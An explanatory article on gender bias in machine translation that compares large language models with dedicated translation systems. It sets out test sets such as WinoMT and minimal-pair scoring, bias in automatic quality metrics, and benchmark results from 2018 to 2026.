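# Gender bias in machine translation: large language models such as ChatGPT compared with dedicated translation systems

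## Why a translator must choose a gender, and how the two kinds of system do it

Gender bias in machine translation is a systematic tendency of software to favor one gender when translating words for people. It occurs mainly when the target language requires a gender that the source text omits or indicates only through a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence. Researchers have documented it for about a decade, mostly in dedicated translation models, which are neural networks built only to translate. Large language models (LLMs), the general text generators behind products such as ChatGPT, now translate too, and it is an open question whether they handle gender better.

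*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) includes two Italian translations that ChatGPT produced in July 2026. The English sentences come from WinoMT, a standard test set, and differ in only one word. In one, a cook makes soup for the housekeeper "because he helped clean the room", and in the other, "because she helped clean the room". ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" as "la governante", which is feminine, both times. Its translation of the "he" sentence also drops the pronoun, as Italian usually does, so nothing in it shows that the housekeeper is a man.

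The same group had seen this error and its reverse ten months earlier. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT translates a farmer whom the English text calls "she" as "il contadino", the masculine form. The housekeeper is arguably a hard case, since the masculine "il governante" ordinarily means a ruler and a translator would have to find another word. The farmer poses no such difficulty, because the feminine "la contadina" is everyday Italian.

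### How languages mark gender

Linguists sort languages into three rough groups. In genderless languages, neither nouns nor pronouns have a gender. Hungarian "ő" means both "he" and "she", and *Translate With Care* (2025) gives Finnish "hän" and Turkish "o" as further examples. Speakers of these languages can still specify a person's gender through vocabulary. Hungarian speakers can add "-nő" (woman) to a job title, so that "doktornő" is a female doctor, according to the annotation guidelines *ConGA* (2026). Basque pronouns are neutral too, but Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) point out in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* that Basque has separate words for a female schoolteacher ("andereño") and a male one ("maisu").

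English marks gender more than some languages and less than others. The pronouns "he" and "she" show gender, but most nouns for people, such as "teacher" or "farmer", do not.

In Italian, Spanish, French and German, every noun has a grammatical gender (masculine, feminine or, in German, neuter), and the articles and adjectives around it have to match. A noun for a person usually takes that person's gender. *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations* (2020) gives the example of "the tall teacher", which becomes either "la maestra alta" or "el maestro alto" in Spanish. All three Spanish words show the teacher's gender, which the English phrase leaves unspecified.

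A translator has to choose a gender only in some directions. From Hungarian into English, the translator must choose a pronoun for "ő", and from English into Italian, an article and a noun ending. In the opposite directions the translator can drop the gender, because the target language doesn't mark it in those places. The choice is also easier to avoid in some languages than in others. English has the singular "they", which can translate "ő", but Italian has no equally settled form, so a translator who wants to avoid a gender there often has to rephrase. Occasionally the grammar leaves gender unmarked, as in the French "l'artiste", but "journaliste" takes "le" or "la", which shows the journalist's gender.

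### Three meanings of "neutral"

A request for "neutral" translation can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from mixing them up.

Sometimes the source text states a person's gender, and the translator has to get it right. In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, Vanmassenhove (2024) reports that Google Translate translated "my husband is a kindergarten teacher" into Dutch as "mijn man is kleuterjuf". This is wrong because "juf" is a word for a woman, and "husband" shows that the teacher is a man.

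It can also mean not favouring one gender when the source states none. *Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023) treats this as an underexplored problem, separate from translating stated gender. Vanmassenhove lists ten short Hungarian sentences, all with "ő", that Google Translate turned into English. In the translations, "she" is beautiful, sews, cooks, raises a child and bakes cakes, while "he" is clever, reads, teaches, does research and makes a lot of money. No single translation is wrong, and the pattern appears only across the list. Counting pronouns would miss it, because five sentences use "she" and five use "he". A fair test has to check which traits and activities are assigned to each gender, as well as the totals. It also needs a baseline, and researchers disagree on whether that should be an even split or the real share of women in each job.

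Finally, "neutral" can describe wording that marks no gender. For "teacher", French offers "enseignant" (masculine) and "enseignante" (feminine), but also "le personnel enseignant" (the teaching staff), which leaves gender unspecified but is less precise. The written form "enseignant-e" instead shows both endings at once, as does the German "Leser\*innen" (readers). *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (2023) groups such inclusive spellings with neutral wording under the label "gender-fair".

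A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. If it translated every "ő" as "he" but never misread a "husband" or a "she", it would get every stated gender right and still leave women out wherever the text didn't specify gender. Gender-neutral wording has the opposite weakness. In the housekeeper sentence, it would discard information that the English gives.

### How each kind of system arrives at a word

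Both kinds of system write a translation one word or word fragment at a time. At each step the network gives every piece in its vocabulary a probability, based partly on the text written so far, and the program picks one, usually the likeliest or one near the top. For "the housekeeper", the important step is the article, because a feminine noun almost always follows "la". Manna and colleagues found that article and noun agreed in 97% to 100% of the translations they examined. So for the translation to be masculine, the "he" two words after "housekeeper" in the English usually has to have enough influence at that step to make "il" likelier than "la".

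A dedicated translation model is usually an encoder-decoder, trained on parallel data (texts paired with their translations). The encoder reads the whole source sentence and turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects both the word and its neighbours. The decoder then writes the Italian one step at a time, using those numbers and the Italian written so far. At each step, a mechanism called attention sets how much each source word counts, which is how "he" can raise the probability of "il". The training data also affect the choice. If nearly all the paired texts put "la" before "governante", the model will give "la" a much higher probability than "il" unless the pronoun has enough influence to offset that pattern.

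Most LLMs are decoder-only, which means that a single network continues a text and no separate part reads the source. According to Vanmassenhove, these models are much larger than dedicated translation systems, and developers train them mainly on text in one language at a time, without carefully assembled translation pairs. To get a translation, the user writes a text whose natural continuation is a translation. Manna and colleagues prompted Llama 2, an LLM from Meta, with the line "Translate the following text from English into Italian", then the label "English:" with the sentence, then the label "Italian:", after which the model wrote the translation. The model's attention covers the instruction, the English sentence and the Italian so far as one continuous text. Developers commonly add instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses, so that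 the model answers a plain request reliably.

Because of this difference, only the LLM can take free-form instructions. Its prompt is ordinary text, so a user can add that the housekeeper is a man, or ask for both a masculine and a feminine version, though the model may still carry out the instruction badly. A typical encoder-decoder treats all its input as text to translate, so it would translate such instructions into Italian too. Engineers can build in narrower controls, and Vanmassenhove describes two: a 2018 model that took a tag for the speaker's gender along with the sentence, and a later method that supplied the missing clue by putting a phrase such as "She told him:" before the text. Both work for the people they were designed to cover, chiefly the speaker and the listener, but neither lets a user make a new kind of request.

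The two designs can no longer be told apart by brand, because a company can change the model behind a translation service such as Google Translate or DeepL. Google Cloud's *Google translation offerings* lists both a standard neural translation model and a "Translation LLM". In December 2025, Yao (2025) announced in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* that Google was adding its Gemini LLM to the consumer service, at first in the United States and India and for translation between English and nearly 20 languages. Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* reports that some users could choose between "Fast" and the Gemini-based "Advanced" in the app.

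DeepL now runs its service on an LLM specialized for translation. According to the schedule in DeepL's *FAQ Classic model sunset*, the company moved the last API traffic off its older model between 27 May and 15 June 2026. The service also takes plain-language instructions, up to ten per request and up to 300 characters each. DeepL's *Learn how to create effective custom instructions to customize your translation behavior* includes a sample instruction to use gender-neutral job titles wherever the target language has them, and describes "Handle gender appropriately" as too vague. The difference in whether systems take instructions therefore holds between types of model, but not always between products. Test results for "DeepL" or "Google Translate" also need a date, because the model behind a product can change. DeepL reserves the right to switch models without announcing it, and Murillo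 and colleagues note that commercial services disclose little about their architecture.

### Google Translate in 2018, and what the errors cost

One of the first systematic tests, *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018), predates this mixing. The researchers took 1,019 occupations from US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists and put each into a sentence meaning "he or she is a ..." in twelve languages that can leave gender open in such sentences, including Hungarian, Turkish, Swahili and Chinese. They then translated the sentences into English with Google Translate and counted the pronouns. Masculine pronouns appeared in 58.9% of cases, feminine ones in 11.8% and neutral ones in 15.9%. In the rest, they could not extract a pronoun.

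Masculine pronouns could be more common in the translations because many jobs really are mostly male, so Prates and colleagues compared the output with the US workforce. They assumed that a translation tool should at worst reproduce existing inequality. On average across the occupations, women made up 35.9% of workers, about three times the share of feminine pronouns in the output.

| Field | Women among US workers | Feminine pronouns | Masculine pronouns |
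|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 87.1% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Education, training and library | 73.0% | 23.5% | 53.0% |
| Architecture and engineering | 16.2% | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0% | 8.6% | 61.9% |

Stereotypes play a part, since feminine pronouns were about ten times as common in healthcare support as in engineering. But they cannot explain why "he" outnumbered "she" in a field where nearly nine in ten workers are women. Explaining that requires a masculine default, meaning that the system tends to use masculine forms unless something pushes it away from them. In construction, however, the share of feminine pronouns was higher than the share of women in the workforce.

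The study has weaknesses. It compares Malay and Yoruba sentences with American jobs. Its overall average also hides large differences between languages. About 34% of the pronouns from Finnish and Hungarian were feminine and none of those from Japanese were, while Basque produced mostly neutral ones. The paper's Hungarian example is also wrong. It presents "ő egy ápolónő", which Google Translate rendered as "she's a nurse", as a sentence without gender, but "ápolónő" ends in "-nő", the suffix for a woman, so "she" is the correct translation. If other job titles in the list had the same ending, the Hungarian figures overstate how often the system used "she" when the source didn't specify a gender. These problems don't overturn the main result, which held in the total for each of the twelve languages in a comparison of masculine and feminine pronouns.

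In December 2018, three months after Prates and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint, Google began to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for some queries. Google explained that its system had learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples on the web and reproduced their biases. Prates and colleagues could not tell whether their work had influenced the change, and noted that it covered few languages and offered nothing for non-binary people.

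The errors create extra work for users. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) had 88 people correct Google Translate output from English into Italian, Spanish or German so that it referred to either a woman or a man. On average, the feminine version of a 250-sentence batch took 2 hours 27 minutes and needed changes to 221 sentences, while the masculine version took 1 hour 8 minutes and needed changes to 64. If translators charge by the amount of editing, customers pay more for the feminine text (by the study's estimate, about €203 rather than €177 for some 5,600 words of English into Italian). If translators charge by the word, they do the extra editing unpaid.

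## How gender bias in translation is measured

Prates and colleagues could count pronouns because they translated into English, which has only a few. Translation from English into Spanish or Italian is harder to score because gender appears in articles, noun endings and adjectives. A test needs sentences with a known right answer and a way to find the relevant word in each translation. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) provided both in a test set called WinoMT, and several later measures build on it.

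### WinoMT step by step

WinoMT has 3,888 English sentences, which Stanovsky and colleagues took from two older tests of whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence identifies two people by their roles and uses a pronoun for one of them, as in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" refers to the doctor, so the doctor is a woman. The sentence doesn't specify the nurse's gender, and the test ignores it.

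To score a system, researchers first have it translate every sentence. An alignment program then matches the English words to the words of the translation, which shows that "the doctor" became, for example, "el doctor". Finally, a grammar tool for the target language identifies the gender of that phrase from its article or ending. If the English doctor is a woman, the masculine "el doctor" counts as wrong. Nobody has to write a correct translation for comparison, so Stanovsky and colleagues could use the same sentences for eight languages.

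Most of the sentences come in two versions, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical according to US labour statistics. "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful" is stereotypical because most American housekeepers are women. Changing "she" to "he" makes the sentence anti-stereotypical. Each set has 1,584 sentences.

WinoMT cannot distinguish between two possible causes of a noun with the wrong gender. The system may have linked the pronoun to the wrong person, or it may have linked the pronoun correctly and still used the stereotypical form.

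Another 240 sentences have a neutral pronoun, and they lower every system's overall score. In 2026 Manna and colleagues reported that Llama 2, translating into Italian, got 80.8% of the masculine sentences right and 23.3% of the feminine ones. Its overall score of 48.9% is consistent with those figures only if all 240 neutral sentences count as errors. The same is true of the other five models in their comparison. A system that got every "he" and "she" right would therefore score about 94% on this test.

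### Scores for sentences that state a gender

Gender accuracy is the share of test sentences in which the translated noun has the gender given in the source. A system that ignored the pronouns would still get about half of the "he" and "she" sentences right, whether it always used masculine forms or always followed the stereotype. A score near 50% is therefore not evidence that a system uses the pronouns.

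Stanovsky and colleagues added two gaps. The first is the score on masculine nouns minus the score on feminine nouns. For this they used F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the nouns the system made masculine that should be masculine, with recall (R), the share of the nouns that should be masculine that the system made so:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If a system uses masculine forms for all of 100 men and 100 women, its masculine recall is 100% and its masculine precision is 50%, which gives a masculine F1 of 66.7%. Its feminine F1 is zero, so the gap between the two F1 scores is 66.7 points. Some later papers report accuracy for each gender instead, which would give the same system a gap of 100 points. F1 gaps and accuracy gaps are therefore not comparable across papers.

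The second gap is the F1 on stereotypical sentences minus the F1 on anti-stereotypical ones. It can be small even when a system strongly favors masculine forms. A system that always writes masculine forms gets half of each set right, so it has no stereotype gap. In the 2019 tests, the Arabic output of the commercial system SYSTRAN came close to this pattern, with a stereotype gap of 5.3 points and a masculine-feminine gap of 49.4.

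None of these scores directly measures whether the pronoun affected the translation. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, therefore scored sentences in pairs that differ only in the pronoun. In one example, an analyst consults a librarian "because she knows a lot about books". The Italian translation should use "la bibliotecaria" for the librarian, or "il bibliotecario" when the pronoun is "he". Minimal pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which both translations are right. The most recent version of the test, by Manna and colleagues, has 1,582 pairs.

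The two measures can rank systems differently. In an invented example, two systems each translate ten pairs of sentences, or twenty sentences. System A matches the noun's gender to the pronoun in two pairs. In the other eight, it uses the same noun for "he" and "she", so one sentence in each pair is right by default. System B matches the gender in five pairs. In the other five, it uses wording whose gender the grammar tool cannot identify, which counts as an error.

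| | Pairs with both right | Pairs with one right | Pairs with none right | Gender accuracy | Minimal pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 | 8 | 0 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| System B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

System A scores higher on gender accuracy but clearly lower on minimal pair accuracy. If gender accuracy on a set of pairs is x, minimal pair accuracy can be anywhere from 2x − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to x. For example, if gender accuracy is 60%, minimal pair accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

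On the pair measure, a system that always uses the same noun scores zero, but one that chose genders at random would get a quarter of the pairs right, so some of a system's correct pairs may be luck. Manna and colleagues also split the correct pairs by whether the job is stereotypically a woman's or a man's. This shows whether a system writes both forms only for jobs like librarian, where "he" contradicts a feminine stereotype, or also for jobs like mechanic.

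In 2026 the group added a measure called prior bias, which shows how a model assigns gender when the source has no "he" or "she". They replaced the pronouns with "they" and adjusted the grammar, as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". Prior bias is the split between masculine and feminine nouns in the translations, so a model that writes 75 masculine nouns and 25 feminine ones has a prior bias of 75% masculine. Together with minimal pair accuracy, it helps to show whether a model that ignores pronouns favours masculine forms. The test is imperfect because a reader could take "they" in some of these sentences to mean both people.

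### What to compare with when the text leaves gender open

Prior bias only describes a split, so a researcher who calls a 75:25 split biased has to say what it should have been. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) uses two reference points: an equal split, as an ideal of equal representation, and the actual shares of men and women in each occupation.

Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, argue for comparing translations with the actual gender makeup of each occupation. In their view, a departure from 50:50 may only reflect the workforce, and a system is biased when it amplifies the existing segregation. One objection is that a system that matched the workforce perfectly would still reproduce its inequalities in every new text.

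Using labour statistics also requires choosing a country. Farkas and Németh translated sentences with 742 occupations from Hungarian into English with Google Translate in April 2020, and counted a pronoun as wrong if most workers in that occupation were of the other gender. By the Hungarian census, 35% of the occupations had the wrong pronoun. By US statistics the figure was 44%, although part of the difference may be due to coverage, since the US data had 239 usable categories and the Hungarian data 485. The researchers also asked 1,000 Hungarian adults how masculine or feminine they considered 100 of the occupations. Measured against these opinions, which are themselves stereotypes, only 20% of the pronouns were wrong.

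A system that always translates a sentence the same way cannot reproduce a 60:40 split between women and men. If 60% of the workers in a job are women, the closest it can come is to write "she" every time, which leaves out the other 40%. Farkas and Németh therefore measured Google Translate against this best fixed answer, because comparing it with the raw percentages would count an error that it could not avoid.

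Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues measure the distance from the reference with a formula they call GRAPE (short for "gender ratio probabilities"):

GRAPE = (observed share − reference share) / reference share

This equals the observed share divided by the reference share, minus one. Zero means a gender appears as often as expected, 1 means twice as often, and −1 means never. The score cannot go above 1 when the reference is an equal split, but it can go much higher with labour statistics, because the reference share it is divided by can be small. The table gives the score of a system that always uses the masculine form.

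| Men among workers in the occupation | Masculine GRAPE if every translation is masculine |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 3.5% | 27.6 |
| 1% | 99 |

The system behaves identically in every row. The 3.5% is the share of men among housekeepers in the Basque Country. Murillo and colleagues report a masculine GRAPE of 23.4 for this occupation in translations into Spanish, which implies that about 85% of the translations were masculine ((23.4 + 1) × 3.5%). The feminine GRAPE for the same translations is only about −0.85, since it cannot fall below −1. The masculine score also depends heavily on the employment statistics used. If the true share of men were 2.5%, the same translations would score about 33.

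A large GRAPE value can therefore result from extremely skewed translations, a very small reference share, or both. An average over occupations will mostly reflect the few jobs that hardly any men (or hardly any women) do. The score that Farkas and Németh use has the same weakness, because it divides by the share of the minority gender. It reached 173 for one occupation, while the median among the biased ones was about 1. A difference in percentage points is easier to compare. By that measure, the housekeeper translations are about 82 points too masculine.

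Pooling all occupations can hide bias, because opposite stereotypes cancel out. The translations of Vanmassenhove's ten Hungarian sentences used "she" five times and "he" five times, so their overall GRAPE would be zero when measured against an equal split.

The third possible reference is a gender-neutral translation, on the grounds that a translation should not add what the source leaves out. GRAPE cannot use this reference because it would have to divide by a reference share of zero. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues leave neutral translations out of the calculation, partly because labour statistics have no neutral category. In their tests, fewer than 15% of translations on average kept the gender open. Researchers who regard neutral wording as the goal have to count neutral translations directly, with different test sets such as GeNTE.

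### Errors in the instruments

The automatic steps also make mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers mark the gender of the noun in samples from every system and language, for a total of 9,600 judgments. The automatic result agreed with theirs 87% of the time on average, nearly as often as the human judges agreed with each other (90%). Still, differences of a few points between two systems may not mean much.

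Some of the errors come from the languages themselves. Hebrew spells the masculine and feminine words for "baker" identically in ordinary writing. French and Italian shorten the article to "l'" before a vowel, which hides the gender. WinoMT also scores only a single noun. In one Spanish translation, Google Translate turned a female baker into the masculine "el panadero" but referred to her as "ella" (she) later in the sentence. WinoMT counts this as wrong, although the translation kept part of the gender information.

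The original scoring method counts an error when the grammar tool finds no gender. Manna and colleagues found that this happened in 9.4% of Llama 2's translations and 12.8% of those by TowerInstruct, a version of Llama 2 trained further for translation. They list garbled translations, missing words, alignment mistakes and limits of the grammar tool as possible causes. Gender-neutral wording can end up in the same category, and the method then penalizes it as much as calling a woman a man. Prior bias leaves these cases out, so the two measures cover slightly different sets of translations.

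Unreadable nouns matter when comparing LLMs with dedicated models. TowerInstruct's gender accuracy is 2.3 points below that of mBART, the best dedicated model in the comparison, and TowerInstruct's share of unreadable nouns is more than five times that gap. Manna and colleagues state that their conclusions would hold even if every unreadable case were correct. That is plausible for the large improvement from Llama 2 to TowerInstruct, but a ranking based on a difference of two or three points is less certain.

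Newer studies use an LLM to find the occupation and its gender. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues measured 98.3% accuracy for this method in French and 99.5% in Greek, on texts they had made for the purpose. Murillo and colleagues checked 100 sentences by hand and found that their LLM had extracted the occupation correctly in 95.5% of cases. These figures are higher than the agreement rate for WinoMT, although the tasks differ. The arrangement is somewhat circular, however, since in *Assumed Identities* Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test texts, labelled the translations and was one of the translation systems tested.

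Most of these tests are weakened by their use of artificial sentences. Stanovsky and colleagues warn that theirs may introduce biases of their own, and that developers could easily tune a system to do well on them. Real text, however, covers few occupations. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues searched more than 250,000 texts from two large collections and found usable examples for only 43 of 436 occupational groups. They then had the LLM generate 9,805 short texts, including news reports, conversations and stories, and asked experts to discard any that were not fluent or that gave the gender away. These texts are more varied than WinoMT's sentences, but they are still artificial.

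### Bias in automatic quality scores

Developers rarely judge a translation system only by how it handles gender. They also use quality estimation, which is software that scores a translation without comparing it to a human one. If those scores depend on gender, a system can lose points for a correct feminine form.

Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested eleven methods of scoring translations, of which seven were specialized neural networks and four were prompted LLMs. They used pairs of professional translations that differed only in the words that mark gender. When the English left the gender open, both versions were equally valid, so the feminine score divided by the masculine score should have been 1. In nearly every combination of method and language, the masculine version scored significantly higher. Most methods also scored gender-neutral translations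 lower than gendered ones.

When the English sentence stated the gender, the researchers counted how often a method failed to give the correct version the higher score. Ten of the eleven methods failed more often on sentences about women, by factors of 1.13 to 1.81. The LLMs also often gave both versions the same score. When the clue to the gender was in the preceding sentence, GPT-4o did this in 38% of cases and the much smaller Mistral 7B in 85%. Mistral 7B also gave the two versions nearly equal scores when the gender was open, but probably because it barely distinguished between them.

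Small differences in score can have larger effects when developers select training data. They often use methods that score translations, and keep only those above a threshold. With a typical threshold for one method, CometKiwi 23 XXL, 75% of the masculine Italian translations passed and 63% of the feminine ones, even though they were equally good. A model trained on the selected data would therefore be trained on fewer feminine forms.

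The evidence that biased quality scores also make translations more biased is weaker. Zaranis and colleagues used a translation model to generate 50 versions of each sentence and a quality score to pick the best. Without this selection, matches with the masculine reference translation outnumbered matches with the feminine one by 45.7 points. Selecting with CometKiwi 22 raised the gap slightly, to 46.8, and selecting with CometKiwi 23 XXL lowered it slightly, to 43.5, even though the XXL version had shown the stronger masculine preference in the direct test.

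*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the direct test with ten methods and 33 language pairs, using LLM-written translations. Every method scored masculine and feminine versions significantly differently, usually favouring the masculine. The direction also followed stereotypes, with the largest masculine advantage for jobs such as plumber and ship's engineer and a smaller feminine advantage for midwives and childcare workers. The sizes of these differences are less certain than their direction. The paper expresses each difference as a percentage of the method's range of scores, but for one method the average difference (0.131) is larger than the whole range (0.126), which is impossible if the range covers all the individual scores.

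Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, found the same preference for masculine translations when they tested five scoring methods in six languages on sentences that leave the gender open. Zaranis and colleagues had already examined two of the methods, both versions of CometKiwi, but not the other three. The ratio of feminine to masculine scores was always below 1, ranging from 0.90 for one method in French to 0.999 for another in Hindi. When the source stated the gender, all five methods scored the correct translation higher at least 94% of the time in German, but only 55% to 79% of the time in Hindi.

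Jang and colleagues also propose a correction. An LLM looks for gender clues in the source and rewrites the translation in the other gender and in neutral wording. An existing method scores all the versions, and a second LLM rates their quality with the alternatives in view. The more the existing method's scores depend on gender, the more weight the second LLM's rating gets in the final score. Combined with CometKiwi 22, the correction moved the French ratio from 0.978 to 0.986 and raised accuracy in Hindi from 55% to 74%. Neutral translations gained less, and their scores stayed below those of gendered translations in all three languages tested, even where the English gave no gender. A system that follows an instruction to write neutrally can therefore still lose points.

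## Tests on sentences that state the person's gender

When Stanovsky and colleagues ran WinoMT in 2019, every system they tried did badly. They tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN from English into eight languages (Amazon did not offer Ukrainian), along with two academic models. Only three of the 31 combinations of commercial system and language had a gender accuracy above 60%. Accuracy ranged from 28.9% for SYSTRAN's Ukrainian to 74.1% for Microsoft's German. The academic models scored 49.4% for the French one and 52.5% for the German one.

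A program that wrote masculine forms in every sentence would score 47%, because 1,826 of the 3,888 sentences have a masculine pronoun. About half of the results from commercial systems were below that. Such low scores are possible partly because the scoring counts a noun as wrong when the grammar tool cannot identify its gender.

Adding an adjective next to the noun could make a system produce a feminine form when a pronoun alone had not. When Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" before the women's job titles and "handsome" before the men's, Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. Google had translated "the baker" as "el panadero" despite a "she" later in the sentence, but with "pretty" added, it produced "la panadera bonita".

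Google Translate has improved since 2019. When Sant, Escolano and colleagues ran WinoMT on it again for *The power of Prompts* (2024), it scored 70.9% in Spanish. The gap between its masculine and feminine F1 scores had shrunk from 23.4 points to 2.2. An LLM that beats the 2019 systems may therefore still score lower than a newer version of Google Translate.

### Base LLMs against dedicated models

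Sant and colleagues compared three LLMs of 6 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) with Google Translate and three open translation models. The LLMs were base models, trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. One was Meta's Llama 2, trained mainly on English. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, where the researchers work, made the other two, Ǎguila and Flor, by further training existing models on text that included Catalan and Spanish. The open translation models were Meta's M2M-100 and NLLB-200, with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, and an English-Catalan model from the Barcelona center.

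A base LLM is more likely to produce a translation if the prompt already contains some, so each prompt began with five example translations, on subjects such as dinosaur feathers and wireless networks. The researchers chose the examples for variety, not to show how to handle gender. The table gives the results from English into Spanish, with accuracy in percent and the gap in F1 points.

| System | Type | WinoMT accuracy | WinoMT masculine-feminine gap | Gold BUG accuracy | MuST-SHE accuracy |
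|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | Service | 70.9 | 2.2 | 47.5 | 95.1 |
| NLLB-200 | Dedicated | 67.2 | 5.1 | 65.2 | 96.0 |
| M2M-100 | Dedicated | 57.9 | 18.2 | 63.8 | 87.4 |
| Flor | Base LLM | 53.4 | 22.6 | 61.2 | 93.3 |
| Llama 2 | Base LLM | 53.1 | 23.6 | 60.2 | 95.1 |
| Ǎguila | Base LLM | 49.3 | 30.8 | 58.8 | 92.2 |

On WinoMT, Google Translate and all the dedicated models beat all the LLMs. This was also true in Catalan, where NLLB-200 led with 60.9%, but the English-Catalan model scored 48.9%, less than one point above Llama 2.

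The LLMs did worst on women in typically male jobs. In the anti-stereotypical Spanish sentences, feminine F1 was 60.6 for Google Translate, 46.2 for NLLB-200, 29.6 for M2M-100 and 12.7 to 22.8 for the LLMs.

Most of these LLMs were also weaker translators in general, but that does not explain Flor's gender errors. Flor translated general texts into Catalan about as well as NLLB-200, according to two standard quality measures, yet its WinoMT accuracy in Catalan was 13 points lower.

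The two other test sets use more natural language. Gold BUG consists of 1,717 real English sentences that people have checked, and like WinoMT it tests whether a noun matches a pronoun. The LLMs came closer to the open translation models here, scoring 59% to 61%, while the translation models scored 64% and 65%. The difference was larger for women, with a feminine F1 between 37 and 47 for the LLMs, 56.5 for M2M-100 and 61.9 for NLLB-200.

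Google Translate's total of 47.5% on Gold BUG, which appears to reverse the WinoMT result, is doubtful. The same paper gives Google 70.8% on the stereotypical sentences in Gold BUG and 51.4% on the anti-stereotypical ones. Its total could be lower than both only if it did very badly on sentences in neither group. Every other system's total lies between its two partial scores in both Spanish and Catalan, as does Google's total in Catalan.

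MuST-SHE comes from TED talks. Its clues to gender include names, word meanings and pronouns, and the scoring checks the translation for particular gendered words. Nearly every system scored above 87%, and the LLMs no longer trailed as a group. All three beat M2M-100 in both languages, and Llama 2 beat Google Translate in Catalan by 91.1% to 89.5%. (Llama 2's 95.1% in Spanish must be a misprint, since it is higher than both of its F1 scores, which imply an accuracy of about 94%.) The LLMs' large deficit on WinoMT therefore seems specific to sentences with two people, where a system has to link a pronoun to one of them and often go against a stereotype.

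Some MuST-SHE sentences give no clue to the person's gender. For these, all the systems produced mostly masculine terms, between about 75% and 94%. Feminine terms appeared mainly where the content was stereotypically feminine.

*Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier comparison, was more favorable to LLMs. It found that LLaMa, the predecessor of Llama 2, showed about as much gender bias as NLLB. But the prompts specified which gender to use in the translation, so this result does not show how LLaMa translates without that instruction.

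### Pairs that differ only in "he" or "she"

The LLMs in the Barcelona benchmark were general text models. In March 2026, Manna and colleagues published a comparison that also included LLMs with extra training in translation. They tested three LLMs with the same design and size (7 billion parameters): Llama 2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct. The translation company Unbabel made TowerBase by training Llama 2 further on single-language and parallel text, then made TowerInstruct by training TowerBase on translation instructions.

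The researchers prompted the LLMs without example translations and compared the results with those of three encoder-decoders that Manna and colleagues had tested in 2025. The table shows the results for translation from English into Italian, in percent.

| System | Type | Gender accuracy | Men | Women | Minimal pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBART | Encoder-decoder | 60.9 | 83.2 | 46.5 | 38.5 |
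| TowerInstruct | LLM, tuned for translation | 58.6 | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 |
| NLLB-200 (small version) | Encoder-decoder | 57.0 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 30.2 |
| Llama 2 | Base LLM | 48.9 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | LLM with further pretraining | 47.4 | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 |
| OPUS-MT | Encoder-decoder | 42.6 | 70.1 | 20.6 | 6.1 |

Even the best system got both versions right in fewer than four pairs out of ten. All the systems scored higher on gender accuracy. OPUS-MT is an extreme case, with a gender accuracy of 42.6% even though it adapted the noun correctly in only about one pair in sixteen.

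The results of LLMs and dedicated translation systems overlap. TowerInstruct did about as well as mBART; the gap between them is roughly 28 of some 1,580 pairs, too few to rank one above the other. The two older-style LLMs without instruction tuning did much worse than mBART and NLLB-200 but better than OPUS-MT.

TowerInstruct and mBART made different errors. For women in typically male jobs, TowerInstruct was right 40.9% of the time and mBART 35.9%. For men in typically female j, mBART was right 71.9% of the time and TowerInstruct 58.4%. The pairs with both versions right followed the same pattern. As a share of all pairs, those with a typically male job made up 18.2% for TowerInstruct and 14.6% for mBART, and those with a typically female job made up 18.5% and 23.8%. Someone concerned mainly about women in male-dominated jobs being translated as men would prefer TowerInstruct, although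 mBART has the higher overall score.

In November 2026 Manna and colleagues extended the pair test to four languages and newer models. They added Gemma 2, a base LLM from Google with 9 billion parameters, as well as GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, which other developers had built on Gemma 2 and tuned for translation. The table gives minimal pair accuracy, in percent, for translation from English.

| Model | Tuned for translation | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
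|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | No | 12.9 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 |
| TowerInstruct | Yes | 33.3 | 43.6 | 37.9 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 2 | No | 10.2 | 20.4 | 10.4 | 23.9 |
| GemmaX2 | Yes | 43.2 | 72.2 | 55.8 | 68.1 |
| TowerPlus | Yes | 64.3 | 87.0 | 70.5 | 79.9 |

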